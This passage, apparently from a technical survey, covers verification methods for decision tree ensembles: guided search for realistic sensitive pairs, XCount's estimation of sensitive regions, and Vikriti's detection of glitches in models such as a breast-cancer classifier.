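How much such a pair matters depends on why the check is being run. If the concern is discrimination, a pair of impossible applicants harms nobody. An attacker can send inputs unlike any in the training data, so a distant pair matters if the attacker can produce it. A proof that no pair exists covers both realistic and unrealistic inputs. But in a model like the one for cod-rna, every feature has a pair somewhere, so the owner learns very little from finding that one exists.

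Varshney and colleagues steer the search towards inputs that resemble the training data in two ways. One is to replace the solver's objective with an estimate of how likely the pair of inputs is. For each feature, they calculate the share of training inputs whose values fall in each interval between thresholds. They multiply these shares over all the features of both inputs, and the solver maximises the logarithm of the product.

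This treats the features as independent, which can mislead. An age of 20 and 30 years of work experience may each be common, but no one has both. The other method therefore uses Z3 to find boxes, each defined by up to three conditions, that contain no training inputs. It then excludes those boxes from the solver's search. A box for people under 25 with more than 20 years of experience would rule out such an applicant.

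They measured the distance from the nearest training input to the region around each counterexample in which the model's output stays constant:

| Search | Average distance |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.57 |
| Empty boxes excluded | 0.31 |
| Likelihood as the objective | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

The combined method found a closer counterexample than the unguided search in about 86% of comparisons. But the distance excludes the features in $F$, so the value that changes may still be unusual.

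The two methods also differ in what a negative answer proves. Changing the objective does not change the set of allowed pairs, so if the solver finds no sensitive pair, the model is insensitive everywhere. Excluding boxes limits a negative answer to the inputs outside them. A sensitive pair might still exist inside a box, and a new applicant's data could fall there.

### Counting sensitive regions

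A single realistic pair does not show how common such pairs are. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, therefore count them. The thresholds of an ensemble divide the input space into boxes, or *regions*, within which the summed score is constant. A region is sensitive if another region satisfies three conditions:

- It agrees with the first on every feature outside $F$.
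- Moving to it crosses at most $d$ thresholds on the features in $F$.
- Its summed score differs from the first one's by more than $G$.

The paper's small example has two features with two thresholds each, which gives nine regions. With $d = 1$ and $G = 80$, two of the nine regions are sensitive to the first feature.

The third condition concerns the score, not the class. The three stumps give eight regions, and crossing the threshold on $x_1$ always changes the sum by 0.6. This exceeds $G = 0.5$, so all eight regions count as sensitive to $x_1$, even though $x_1$ can never change the decision. Detecting changed decisions would require adding the condition that the two sums lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

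To count the regions exactly, one can turn the ensemble into an *algebraic decision diagram*. This is a graph of yes-or-no tests that ends in numbers, like a tree, but merges identical parts. Diagrams are easy to add and subtract, but the one for a whole ensemble quickly becomes too large for memory. XCount, the tool that Naik and colleagues built, divides the work instead:

1. Choose two settings of the features in $F$ that are at most $d$ thresholds apart.
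2. Prune every tree for each setting, and turn the pruned trees into diagrams.
3. For each tree, subtract one diagram from the other, then add up the differences. A tree that doesn't test any feature in $F$ contributes nothing.
4. Mark the ends where the total exceeds $G$, and count the settings of the other features that lead there.
5. Repeat for every such pair of settings.

Adding up these counts would overstate the total, because the same region can appear with several partners. XCount therefore keeps a random sample of the regions it finds and removes those that turn up again before drawing new ones. Whenever the sample becomes too large, it drops each region with probability one half. At the end, it divides the sample size by the probability that a region is still in the sample.

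A theorem guarantees that the estimate lies within a chosen percentage of the true count with a chosen probability. For a 10% error and 90% probability, the sample needs only about 6,600 regions, however many there are in total.

Naik and colleagues tested 3,194 cases from ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and allowed 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. XCount solved 1,552 of them, the best general-purpose counting program solved 721, and the method using a single large diagram solved 153. Where an exact count was available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. XCount failed on more than half of the cases, and regularly failed on ensembles with more than 400 distinct thresholds. Counting is therefore practical only for much smaller models than SViM can check.

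They suggest that a regulator might allow a credit-scoring model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. This share counts regions rather than applicants, so a narrow region between two close thresholds counts as much as one that contains thousands of people, and empty regions count too. Weighting each region by the number of people in it would bring the measure closer to what a regulator cares about.

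In another experiment, they trained models on the Adult census data with increasing L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the leaf scores. Accuracy stayed at about 86%, while the number of sensitive regions fell. They take this as evidence that the count detects overfitting. Part of the fall may have occurred only because the penalty shrinks the leaf scores while the required difference stayed fixed at 0.5.

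### Glitches

Sensitivity allows the chosen feature to change by any amount, so it does not distinguish a sensible long-range trend from an erratic jump. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for places where the output jumps one way and straight back as a feature rises. In their example, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

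A *glitch* consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature $i$, with $x$ in the middle. The output at $x$ must be higher than at both ends or lower than at both ends. The magnitude of the glitch is

$$\frac{\min\{\,|f(x) - f(x^-)|,\ |f(x) - f(x^+)|\,\}}{x^+_i - x^-_i},$$

so two large jumps close together give a high value. Here $f$ can be the class or the score. Stumps A and B from the section on graph search form a glitch in the score. Their sum rises from 0.3 to 1.6 as $x_1$ passes 10 and falls back to 0.3 as it passes 12, which gives a magnitude of just under $1.3/2 = 0.65$. The class never changes, because the sum stays positive.

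If a small change in the input can change the output by at most $L$ times as much, no glitch has a magnitude above $L/2$. This is because the middle input lies within half the total distance of one of the ends, which limits the smaller jump. The bound does not apply to boosted trees, which have no finite $L$ because their scores jump at every threshold.

Chandra and colleagues argue that checking for glitches separates errors from reasonable behaviour better than checking robustness does. On the ijcnn1 model, a robustness verifier found 258 violations around 2,200 test inputs. In 35 cases, nearby training inputs also had different labels, so the change of class was expected. In 137 cases, all the nearby labels agreed, and in 86 there were too few nearby training inputs to tell. A glitch can also reflect a real pattern, as in one of their plotted examples, where the training data explain the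 change of direction.

We can judge whether a finding matters from the training labels or from expert opinion. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted probability of a malignant tumour dropped sharply and then rose again within a tiny range of one feature, the average number of concave points on the cell boundaries. More concave points usually indicate a higher risk. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this dip was an anomaly.

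Finding glitches is NP-complete for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues nevertheless report that their solver-based tool, Vikriti, handles most models with up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 and hundreds of features within about an hour and a half. It found glitches in almost every model they tested.

They leave open how to train models without glitches. XGBoost's monotone constraints are a partial answer, since they can stop a score from rising and then falling back as a feature increases. The large-spread rule helps less. It keeps thresholds on the same feature in different trees more than $2k$ apart. A glitch needs at least two thresholds on the same feature, so any glitch narrower than $2k$ must come from a single tree.
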